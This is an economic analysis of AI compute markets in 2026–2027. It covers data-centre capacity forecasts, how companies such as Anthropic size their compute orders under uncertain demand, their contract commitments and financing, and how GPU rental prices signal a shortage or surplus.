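Jefferies calculates from chip volumes that AI data centres could need around 30 gigawatts in 2026. It is unclear whether this figure covers only the year's new chips or all installed chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives an estimate of over 10 gigawatts for the chips that existed in January. If the Jefferies figure covers all installed chips, 2026 adds about 20 gigawatts of chips. Applying the 75% revenue growth that Nvidia expects to all suppliers gives about 35 gigawatts of new chips in 2027. That is probably too high, since more expensive memory accounts for part of the revenue.

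Knight Frank's *Data Centres* (2026) forecasts that the world's live IT capacity for all uses will rise from 60.0 gigawatts in 2025 to 73.6 in 2026 and 93.1 in 2027. SemiAnalysis's *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts far more growth, with 50 gigawatts added in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner has guessed that about 25 will be added that year.

| Year | New chips, gigawatts | New powered space, gigawatts | Binding constraint |
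| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | at least 7 | 9 | powered space |
| 2026 | about 20 | 14 | probably powered space |
| 2027 | about 35, plus any left over | 19 to 50 | either |

The 14 gigawatts for 2026 looks too low. Nvidia's sales alone are running at over 14 gigawatts a year, and its customers would be unlikely to keep doubling their orders if they had nowhere to put the racks. Some of the new racks replace older servers, so not all of them need new space.

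Knight Frank's 19 gigawatts for 2027 is even harder to believe. Ontiveros and colleagues count over 24 gigawatts at just 40 campuses due that year, most of them more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already outside. MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) also found over 47 gigawatts under construction worldwide in December 2025. At typical building speeds, much of that should open by mid-2027, but Knight Frank's forecasts total only 33 gigawatts over the two years. SemiAnalysis' 50 gigawatts could still be too high, since it is half the total that JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) forecasts for the five years to 2030.

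If 6 gigawatts of chips are left over from 2026, builders need 41 gigawatts of space in 2027 to run every chip. Under SemiAnalysis' forecast, all the chips would run and 9 gigawatts of space would stand empty, so the tight supply of wafers and memory would be the limit. Under Gerstner's figure of 25 gigawatts, 16 gigawatts of chips would sit in storage. Evidence from construction sites favours a figure well above 25 gigawatts, so chips are at least as likely as power to be the limit in 2027. In a Futurum survey, 26% of buyers named the supply of accelerators as their biggest constraint and 23% named power and cooling.

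Power may well be the main limit again in 2028, when TSMC's new fabs add more chips. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) reports that American developers could be 32 gigawatts short, or 34% of what they need, even after counting possible supply from gas turbines and fuel cells. The same 34% shortfall worldwide would put capacity about four months behind schedule at 3.4-fold annual growth, and nearly seven months behind at 2.1-fold.

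## Deciding how much capacity to buy before demand is known

A company that wants more capacity in 2028 has to order much of it in 2026, before it knows how many users it will have. Anthropic (2026), for example, signed an agreement in April for several gigawatts of Google's TPUs that it expected to come online from 2027. A company needs nine times its present capacity after two years if demand triples every year, and a hundred times if demand grows tenfold every year.

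Ordering for the higher figure is risky because many large contracts are take-or-pay, which means the customer pays for a minimum amount of capacity even if it uses less. So even a well-informed company may order less than it will probably need.

### The newsvendor rule

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy newspapers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come, and can't sell the leftovers the next day. Suppose an AI company pays $50 for a unit of capacity and sells its output for $100. If the company has one unit too few, it loses a margin of $50. If it has one too many, it loses the $50 it paid. Another unit is worth buying as long as

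chance of needing it × lost margin > chance of not needing it × cost of an idle unit

The company should stop buying when the two sides are equal, which happens when

chance of having enough = lost margin / (lost margin + cost of an idle unit)

At a 50% margin, this ratio is 50/(50 + 50), or one half, so a company that forecasts without bias and follows the rule exactly will run short half the time.

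The risk of bankruptcy raises the cost of an idle unit above its price, because a company that can't pay its bills loses the whole business. If this risk adds $50 to the expected cost of each idle unit, the chance of having enough falls to 50/(50 + 100), or one third. A company that buys the right amount is then short two-thirds of the time.

The table converts these chances into capacity orders. It assumes a 10% chance that demand grows less than threefold before the capacity arrives, a 10% chance that it grows more than tenfold, and a middle estimate of 5.5-fold growth.

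| Case | Lost margin | Cost of an idle unit | Chance of having enough | Order, as a multiple of today's demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% margin | $50 | $50 | 50% | 5.5 |
| Bankruptcy risk adds $50 per idle unit | $50 | $100 | 33% | 4.5 |
| Same, but each refused sale also loses $50 of later business | $100 | $100 | 50% | 5.5 |
| No bankruptcy risk, and idle units can be resold for $25 | $50 | $25 | 67% | 6.7 |

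If demand does grow tenfold, the company that ordered 4.5 times its present needs will turn away 55% of it.

The third case matters because customers can switch. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that when Anthropic capped usage during peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Even so, the article says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has signalled he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much capacity.

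The amount a company should buy under this rule is also sensitive to its margin. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving tokens in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion, which is a margin of 85% counting only serving costs. With no bankruptcy risk, a company with that margin should buy enough to have an 85% chance of meeting demand. For it to be short more than half the time, the risk of bankruptcy would have to add nearly five times a unit's price to the loss from leaving that unit idle. Caution about demand is therefore only part of the reason for shortages, which also occur because companies underestimate growth and suppliers sell out.

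### Amodei's version of the problem

Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports how Amodei described this choice at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. He said that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, but that he didn't know whether it would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026. Data centres take one or two years to build, so the company already had to decide how much computing it would need in 2027. He wanted to buy an amount that Anthropic could afford even in the "10th percentile scenario", one worse than 90% of the outcomes it considers possible. The amount it could buy beyond that, he said, depended on its margins.

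In the table, the 10th percentile is threefold growth. At a 50% margin, the revenue from three units pays for six, which is more than the middle estimate of 5.5. Amodei's rule would then leave the company with enough capacity slightly more than half the time.

But the revenue also has to pay for research. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei gave the simplified example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for customers and half for research, and earns $150 billion. Each unit of computing that serves customers brings in three times its cost. In the 10th-percentile case, revenue from three units of demand covers nine units of computing, of which 4.5 serve customers. If the company bought only those nine units, it could serve less than the middle estimate of demand and would run short about two-thirds of the time.

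The company can, however, move chips from research to customers. In the same example, if customers want $70 billion of computing, the company earns $210 billion and makes a profit of $110 billion, but has only $30 billion of computing left for research. If customers want just $30 billion, it loses $10 billion and has $70 billion of computing left for research. Researchers may therefore face a shortage well before customers do. A very profitable year can mean that the company bought too little computing.

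Amodei also told Patel that if he assumed tenfold annual growth would continue, he would expect revenue to rise from $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and could order $1 trillion of computing a year for five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company. This example is harsher than necessary because the company commits all its expected revenue to computing. If it committed half, it would order $500 billion a year and could easily pay with $800 billion of revenue. But Amodei's conclusion would still hold in another case he gives, where revenue grows fivefold a year and reaches only $250 billion, half the annual bill.

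Demand soon exceeded his plan. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had prepared for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Growing tenfold in a year means growing 1.8-fold in a quarter, and growing 80-fold means tripling in a quarter, so after three months demand was already about 70% above the plan.

Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed sharply, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If sustained for a year, those rates would increase revenue about 35-fold and 4.6-fold. Projecting a single quarter's growth two years ahead would have given a forecast that was far too high or far too low.

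### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic had to disclose its contracts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with American regulators on 26 October and amended it twice in the following weeks. Press reports give very different totals for its commitments. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing alone and as much as $750 billion with leased chips. The amendments raised the total further. By 10 November it was $900.9 billion, most of it for computing and the infrastructure around it (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

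| Period | Commitments, $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 |
| 2031 to 2045 | about 449 |
| Total | 900.9 |

Half of the total falls after 2030, so it is a poor guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills in the next few years. Much of it is nevertheless a firm commitment. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports take-or-pay minimums of $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so a late data centre also delays the bill. Once the capacity is delivered, Anthropic has to pay for it even if it goes unused.

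Other commitments may never turn into chips. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the first amendment, about a quarter, was for arrangements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions such as the supplier obtaining financing, facilities or permits. Only $4.3 billion of this uncertain portion falls due before October 2027.

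Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had signed contracts worth about $10.8 billion in future revenue. Anthropic now offers discounts to customers who commit to a minimum over several years, which passes some of its risk on to them.

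Whether Anthropic has bought too much computing capacity depends on its growth over the next year. It has $70.7 billion of computing commitments due in the four quarters to September 2027, and Cape Fear Advisors calculated its revenue for that period on two assumptions. If growth keeps slowing, revenue will be $81.7 billion and the commitments will take 87% of it, leaving little for salaries and everything else. If revenue keeps growing 47% a quarter, it will be $193.6 billion and the commitments will take 37%, but Anthropic will probably need to buy more computing.

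Anthropic's cash and credit make bankruptcy less likely than Amodei's examples suggest. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the share sale raised another $81.3 billion. If the payments to 2030 are fairly even, that money would cover them until about early 2029 even without revenue, but would leave nothing for other costs. Anthropic can therefore afford to take more risk when ordering capacity than it could in early 2026.

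### Buying compute at short notice

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, 77% more than in the second, while revenue rose 47%. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that these costs rose from 48% of revenue to 58%. About half the quarter's compute, $5.0 billion, came from short-term commitments, which according to the filing cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones.

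Anthropic doesn't state the premium, but the figures allow a crude estimate. At 48% of revenue, the bill would have been about $8.2 billion, $1.7 billion less than it was. If the premium explains the whole difference, the same short-term compute would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, so Anthropic paid about 50% more for it. This estimate is too low if greater efficiency offset part of the premium, and too high if Anthropic also expanded its research faster than its revenue.

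A company that can buy compute late, even at a high price, should commit to less in advance. Suppose capacity costs $50 under a long contract and $75 at short notice, and its output still sells for $100. Having one unit too few then costs the company only the extra $25, so under the newsvendor rule it should commit to enough capacity to cover demand with a probability of 25/(25 + 50), or one third. It would buy more at short notice the other two-thirds of the time and still earn a margin on it. But this plan fails if nobody has spare compute to sell.

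In 2026 SpaceX had spare chips after taking over xAI and its Colossus clusters. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice. Forlini reports that later deals raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX's largest customer in the third quarter, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, paid it $5.028 billion. That is close to Anthropic's short-term spending.

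So xAI had bought more capacity than it could use, Anthropic had bought less than it needed, and one contract corrected both mistakes. Idle capacity costs its owner little when competitors are short, because the owner can rent it out, but it costs much more when every company has bought too much at once.

Either company can use the 90-day exit. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that SpaceX could give notice in January 2027 and withdraw the first part of the capacity by early April. Nearly all the conditional commitments fall due after September, so Anthropic might need replacement capacity for several months.

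Anthropic is also trying to delay its largest spending decisions. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners secure land and power for data centres that serve only Anthropic, and the company waits to order accelerators until it knows better what it needs. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of the $44 billion cost of a gigawatt of capacity, so the early commitment covers only about a third of the cost. However, accelerators may be sold out by the time Anthropic wants them.

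### Who lends the money, and on what terms

AI companies don't need the full price of their data centres in cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created only to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips, and the chips' supplier, Broadcom, has promised to cover much of any remaining loss.

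| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Lenders charged 2.75 percentage points more on the B loan than on the A2 loan, which would come to $660 million a year on $24 billion. That gap overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the B lenders are also repaid last.

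Google provides similar support for the buildings. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if the tenant, the cloud company Fluidstack, stops paying rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Much of the money was in place before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, which is good evidence that lenders will take risks on a leading AI company. Dina reports a larger deal since then, a $63 billion lease of Broadcom chips in which Broadcom again covers losses. But if demand for AI fell, Broadcom would have to compensate the lenders while also losing chip sales.

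Smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds, have a harder time because they borrow to buy the accelerators they rent out, and few have another business to support the debt. In October Elon Musk wrote that "debt markets have almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk runs SpaceX, which competes with them, so his word alone isn't strong evidence, but Anthropic's filing confirms the risk. Cape Fear Advisors reports that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to one such company, Lambda, ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building, and that another, Nscale, has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing.

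Some of the financing is also circular. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, Forlini reports, and Anthropic spends much of its money on their chips and clouds. According to Sources, Amodei said at the DealBook Summit that he saw nothing wrong with such deals in principle, but warned that a company could overextend itself by making too many of them. A fall in demand could hurt the investor, the supplier and the customer together, and sound projects could also struggle to get credit.

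### How a shortage turns into a glut

Construction delays can produce a surplus even if demand never falls. In the invented example below, demand has been tripling every year and capacity takes two years to arrive. Buyers therefore order enough capacity for nine times current demand, which is the right amount if the tripling continues. After year 1, demand growth slows to 50% a year.

| Year | Demand | Capacity | Share of capacity in use |
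| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| 2 | 450 | 900 | 50% |
| 3 | 675 | 2,700 | 25% |
| 4 | 1,013 | 2,700 | 38% |

Buyers see the slowdown in year 2 and stop ordering, but the capacity they ordered in year 1 still arrives in year 3, when the glut is at its worst. Demand doesn't fill the existing capacity until year 7, and if buyers wait until then to order again, another shortage follows.

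Shortages can also make buyers order more than they need. A buyer who expects to receive only half of an order may ask for twice as much, or place the same order with two suppliers. If three buyers need 100 units each and all do this, suppliers see orders for 600 and may expand to meet them. The buyers cancel the excess once deliveries improve. Take-or-pay contracts discourage over-ordering because they make cancelling expensive. Firm minimums are therefore a better guide to demand than conditional commitments or non-binding requests.

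American telecom companies built far more capacity than they needed around 2000. In the late 1990s many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than 12-fold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs found in 1998 that it was roughly doubling every year. Companies nevertheless borrowed heavily to lay tens of millions of miles of optical fibre, while new equipment greatly increased how much data each strand could carry. In 2001 the investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that less than 3% of the capacity was in use. Traffic kept growing throughout, but Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom, with assets of $107 billion, followed in July in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

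In 2026, users are filling AI companies' new chips as they arrive, whereas most of the fibre carried no traffic before the crash. But a glut of chips would waste more of the investment. Fibre lasts for decades, and later owners bought it cheaply and put it to use. An accelerator left idle for three years loses most of its value, because newer chips do the same work with less power.

### How fast demand must grow to fill the new capacity

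Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, calculates how much growth the planned construction needs. Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, measures capacity in memory bandwidth. Announced plans would raise capacity 2.6-fold by 2029, while better software and smaller models cut the data moved per token by 30% a year. If the number of tokens grows by a factor g each year and capacity is full in 2026, then

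share of capacity in use in 2029 = (g × 0.7)³ / 2.6

At g = 1.5, demand is 45% of capacity, and many owners couldn't repay their debts. At g = 2, demand is about 106% of capacity, so token use has to roughly double every year to keep the chips busy.

Matsuoka estimates capacity growth at only about 1.4-fold a year, far below the other near-term estimates. Faster construction makes it harder to keep the chips busy.

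| Yearly growth in capacity | Yearly growth in tokens needed to fill it |
| --- | --- |
| 1.4-fold (Matsuoka) | 2.0-fold |
| 2.1-fold (from Nvidia's revenue outlook) | 3.0-fold |
| 3.4-fold (Epoch AI) | 4.9-fold |

If the whole market grew 4.6-fold a year, like Google's API traffic, and capacity grew 3.4-fold, a small surplus would build up. Tenfold growth in demand would leave a shortage in all three cases. Uncertainty about demand therefore makes both a shortage and a surplus possible.

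Matsuoka also works through four cases with capacity held to the announced plans.

| Case | Yearly growth in tokens | Yearly fall in data per token | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 6-fold, slowing to 2-fold by 2030 | 30% | The shortage never ends, and demand is twenty times capacity by 2031 |
| Base | 2.2-fold throughout | 30% | Capacity stays nearly full through 2027 |
| Downside | 3-fold in 2026, slowing to 1.1-fold by 2030 | 35% | Demand for bandwidth peaks around 2028, and under 60% of capacity is in use in 2030 |
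| Worst | 2.5-fold, slowing to 1.2-fold or less | 40% | Demand peaks in 2027 and the crash comes in 2028 |

Matsuoka puts the probability of a crash at 25% and the probability that demand absorbs all the capacity at 20%. The remaining 55% covers outcomes that differ mainly in who earns the profits. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and the crash estimate rose from 15% to 30% before falling to 25% over five rounds of revision.

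The case for a crash rests on companies rationing their staff's use of tokens and on Meta and xAI renting out chips, both of which had begun by early 2026. Matsuoka takes the rentals as a sign that Meta and xAI had lowered their own forecasts, but they could equally mean that the two companies' models were less popular than their competitors'. Matsuoka wanted two more quarters of data before deciding whether demand had slowed. The ninefold rise in spending on OpenRouter is evidence against a slowdown so far, although prices per token fell in late 2026.

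If a glut does come, the chips will probably keep running. On Matsuoka's assumptions, an accelerator bought in 2026 costs about $2.76 an hour over four years, of which only about 40 cents is for electricity and operations. Once the owner has paid for it, renting it out at any price above 40 cents an hour is better than switching it off. Rents could therefore fall by more than 80% without owners taking capacity off the market. Lenders would lose heavily and orders for new data centres would collapse, while users would have cheap inference until demand caught up.

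## Reading rental prices for signs of shortage or surplus

Companies that need more accelerators than they own can rent them at a price per chip per hour. Because rental prices can change within weeks, while a new fab or data centre takes years to build, these prices are an early sign of whether demand has exceeded capacity. Different kinds of rental prices moved in opposite directions in 2026, so an analyst has to know which to watch.

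### Why the rent of an old chip should fall

Suppose a new chip rents for $6 an hour and an old one produces a third as many tokens. Nobody who can get the new chip will pay more than $2 for the old one, so

highest rent for the old chip = rent of the new chip × (output of old chip / output of new chip)

If a chip rents for $6 an hour and next year's chip rents for the same price but produces six times as much, the old chip's maximum rent drops to $1 an hour. This limit disappears when the new chips are sold out, because renters then have to bid for whatever chips are available. Rising rent for an outdated chip is therefore good evidence of scarcity.

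Rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a Hopper-generation chip, fell as expected for more than two years. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, a fall of 44% at the midpoint. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from spring 2026, most of the industry expected prices to fall further as the newer Blackwell chips arrived, but H100 prices rose.

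Rents can also rise without growth in demand. When memory prices jumped in early 2026, server makers raised their own prices by even more, and SemiAnalysis found that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. More expensive new servers push up the rent of old ones, so part of the early rise in rents came from reduced supply.

### Which price to watch

| Kind of rental | Typical customer | How the price behaves |
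| --- | --- | --- |
| On-demand, at an advertised rate | Anyone who needs chips for hours or days | Stays fixed for long periods, then jumps |
| Spot | Users who can tolerate interruption | Moves quickly, on small volumes |
| One-year contract | Startups, and large buyers who have run short | Responds early when supply tightens |
| Four- to five-year contract | AI labs renting 50 megawatts or more | Negotiated privately and locked in |

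Advertised rates are easy to collect but often well above what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 on 16 October, while the median advertised rate that week was $3.53, or 29% higher. The two measures cover different providers and days, so the gap is only a rough measure of the discount. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* finds similar gaps for two Blackwell chips in April. The B200 averaged $3.82 in private trades against $5.24 listed, and the newer B300 averaged $4.03 against $5.20.

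Spot prices can be far higher. In the spring, SemiAnalysis saw customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, more than three times the average price in private trades.

The H100's history shows how badly an index can mislead when it relies on advertised prices.

| Month | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
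| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | sold out | $1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

Between October and March, the one-year price rose 38% at the midpoint, while the composite index fell 1%. The composite gives the most weight to the largest cloud companies, whose list prices probably changed little. On-demand rates did not move until the chips had sold out. SemiAnalysis explains that providers of on-demand chips usually fix a price and let the share of chips in use vary, so the share in use is a better guide to demand than the price.

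Prices on one-year contracts are the most useful for detecting a shortage, since these contracts attract customers who could not get chips elsewhere. The prices are private, so SemiAnalysis estimates them from a monthly survey of over 100 buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis also arranges some rentals and sells the detailed data.

Even prices from actual trades are noisy. Compute Desk found that the B300 was cheaper than the B200 on most of the 52 days when both traded, although the B300 is the better chip. One week's price movement may therefore be very weak evidence of a shortage or surplus.

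### From a soft market to a shortage

In November 2025, new chips still seemed to be easing the market. The investor Tunguz reports that the B200 then cost only $0.28 an hour more to rent than the H200 (a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100) because so many B200s had become available.

H100 spot prices were already rising by then, from $2.71 in November to $3.12 in January, according to *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market* (2026), published by a lender to GPU operators. Amazon also raised its list price for H200 servers by 15%. Customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February. By March, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for just 64 Hopper chips had none available, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

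By spring the gap between B200 and H200 rents had widened to $1.80. Tunguz interprets this as a sign that older chips were losing value. But Hopper rents were rising too, so more likely Blackwell rents were rising faster.

The increases continued until autumn. The table combines Compute Desk's private trades, the research firm AIMultiple's median advertised rates as cited by the cloud marketplace Akash Network, and the market prices in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

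| Chip | April, private trades | August, advertised | 28 November, implied market price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | – | $3.38 | $2.95 |
| H200 | – | $4.47 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $3.82 | $6.22 | $9.52 |
| B300 | $4.03 | $7.98 | $10.85 |

The columns measure different things, so the growth rates between them are only approximate. Three of the four November prices are well above the advertised rates for August, and advertised rates usually overstate what customers pay. Prices for those three chips therefore probably rose more than the table shows.

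The H100 is the exception. It has the same processor as the H200 but 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory instead of 141. By late November the H200 cost 2.3 times as much, probably because agents, with their long contexts, need chips with more memory. An analyst who followed only the H100, the chip with the longest price history, would have missed most of the rise after the spring.

On Nvidia's earnings call in November, the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that customers were renewing long Hopper leases at up to twice the original price. 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese report on the call, adds that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since launch. "Up to twice" describes only the most extreme renewals, and Nvidia benefits when buyers believe that its chips hold their value. In the spring, SemiAnalysis had found customers renewing H100s at the same rate as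 two or three years earlier, which would still be remarkable for a chip that Nvidia has since replaced twice.

### The fall in November

SpaceX, which had been renting chips to Anthropic and Google since the spring, cut its hourly prices for small Blackwell clusters from $15–$15.50 to $10–$12. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* reports the cut, citing a SemiAnalysis client note that puts the new price close to what the large customers pay.

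According to the same note, Anthropic will not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering them from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price at the time.

Other prices fell too. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, cites Ornn's price index, which tracks completed rentals. By late November the B300's price was 24% below its mid-October level, while the H200's had fallen 16% and the B200's about 9% since early November. In early December SemiAnalysis announced that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 had fallen 10% in November. This was the first monthly fall for most of those contracts, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

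The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say AI startups were quietly looking for someone to take over their servers. Such subletting points to a surplus only if the startups have to accept less than they pay. SemiAnalysis had also seen subletting in the spring, when renters could do it at a profit.

Rents remain very high for a market in surplus. Even after its rent fell, the B300 rented for nearly four times Matsuoka's estimate of an owner's full cost, which was $2.76 an hour. Even if higher memory prices had since doubled that cost, the rent would still be about twice the new cost.

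Kress's figures give a similar result. She assumed a one-gigawatt data centre earns nearly $50 billion a year, or about $12 an hour for each of its roughly 480,000 chips. That revenue would cover Epoch AI's estimated capital cost of $44 billion in less than a year. Competition should eliminate returns this large once supply catches up, so rents could fall a long way before they indicated a glut.

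### Why rents fell

SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in rental prices to new supply. 华尔街见闻 lists more than 600 megawatts from Nvidia and its partners, mostly on contracts of one to three years, and up to 3 gigawatts that SpaceX is building. Another 300 megawatts became available when new American export rules displaced overseas customers. SemiAnalysis assumes roughly 480 GB300s per megawatt, so the 600 megawatts from Nvidia and its partners would alone add about 290,000 chips.

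Most of this capacity opens in 2027, but it can lower contract prices earlier. Buyers can already book 20,000 GB300s for February, so they have less reason to accept a high price now. Owners also want to sign tenants before the new chips arrive. Parekh reports that SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceX cut its prices first because most of its leases are short.

Tight credit helps explain why rents had risen so far. Chip owners can borrow more easily against a five-year contract with a large tenant, so nearly all new capacity went into such contracts and very little was left for shorter ones. If 950 of 1,000 chips are on five-year contracts and other customers want 80 chips, they have only 50 to compete for. They may bid the rent up sharply, even though 30 more chips, 3% of the total, would end the shortage. Short-term rents in 2026 therefore probably exaggerated the shortage across the whole market,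 and their fall could also exaggerate how much it has eased.

The evidence for weaker demand comes partly from business spending. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) cites Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, who finds that the businesses using AI most are slowing their spending fastest. Falling token prices explain part of that slowdown, but they also limit the rent a provider can afford. According to Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% after late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. At the new rent and token price, a provider would have to sell 2.9 times as many tokens per chip to keep the same ratio of revenue to rent.

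New supply explains the price changes of individual chips better than weaker demand does. In a slump, renters should give up the least efficient chips first, so rental prices should fall most for older chips. But EconoTimes reported that in the week to 28 November, the price of the newer B300 fell 5.7%, while the H100 rose 2.1% and the H200 rose 14.7%. Anthropic may be giving up its H200s as part of ordinary replacement, since it expects newer chips in 2027.

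The number of chips rented would be stronger evidence. New supply lowers rents and raises the number rented, whereas weaker demand lowers both. SemiAnalysis says that trading volume has increased, but it has not published the figures needed to check this. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", which could result from either new supply or weaker demand.

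Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, argues that an average price hides two markets. In IT之家's *马斯克在线急租现成的英伟达GB300算力，专供Grok推理* (2026), he says that rents are rising sharply for large clusters with fast networks and falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips that do not need such networks. This is plausible because training a large model requires thousands of closely connected chips, while many inference jobs can run on a few. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports that clusters of 1,024 or more GPUs remain scarce even at premium prices.

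SpaceX's prices give weaker support. Before November, its small customers paid more per chip than its large ones, and the November cut only brought the two prices together. SpaceX is also offering 50,000 H200s for less than the market price, although that discount may reflect the chips' age.

Musk has also said that SpaceX's average rent per GPU is rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). An average can rise even when every rent falls, if the mix shifts toward more expensive chips. If half of a company's chips rent for $6.50 and half for $11, the average is $8.75. If those rents fall to $5 and $10.50 but three-quarters of the chips are the more expensive kind, the average rises to $9.13.

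Musk also has a strong interest in high rents. 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？* cites an estimate by the investment bank Nomura that SpaceX will take 20 to 40% of Nvidia's 72-chip racks next year, far more than it needs for its own use.

Yet SpaceX is also trying to rent chips. Musk says it urgently needs GB300s to run its Grok models, so it can use the unrented part of its Colossus 2 cluster for training. He will accept only chips that are already running. 快科技's *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026) points out that this rules out racks not yet in service, such as some that Amazon bought last year for $5 billion. If Musk's request is serious, working chips may be scarce in December while chips for February delivery are plentiful.

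### What to expect in early 2027

More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different forecasts.

| Explanation | Forecast for the coming months |
| --- | --- |
| New supply | Contracts of one to three years get cheaper and the number of chips rented rises, but chips already running stay expensive until the new clusters open |
| Weaker demand | Older chips lose value fastest, more startups sublet at a loss, and some chips stay idle even at lower rents |
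| Tight credit had inflated short-term rents | Short-term rents fall towards five-year rates, which change little |
| Separate markets | Large, well-connected clusters become dearer while small ones become cheaper |

New supply in a market with few chips available for short-term rental seems the best explanation for November's prices. The added supply could still lead to a surplus if orders exceed use by too much. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. SemiAnalysis considers current demand strong but forecasts that spending on accelerators will fall 28% in 2028, to $758 billion, which implies about $1.05 trillion in 2027.

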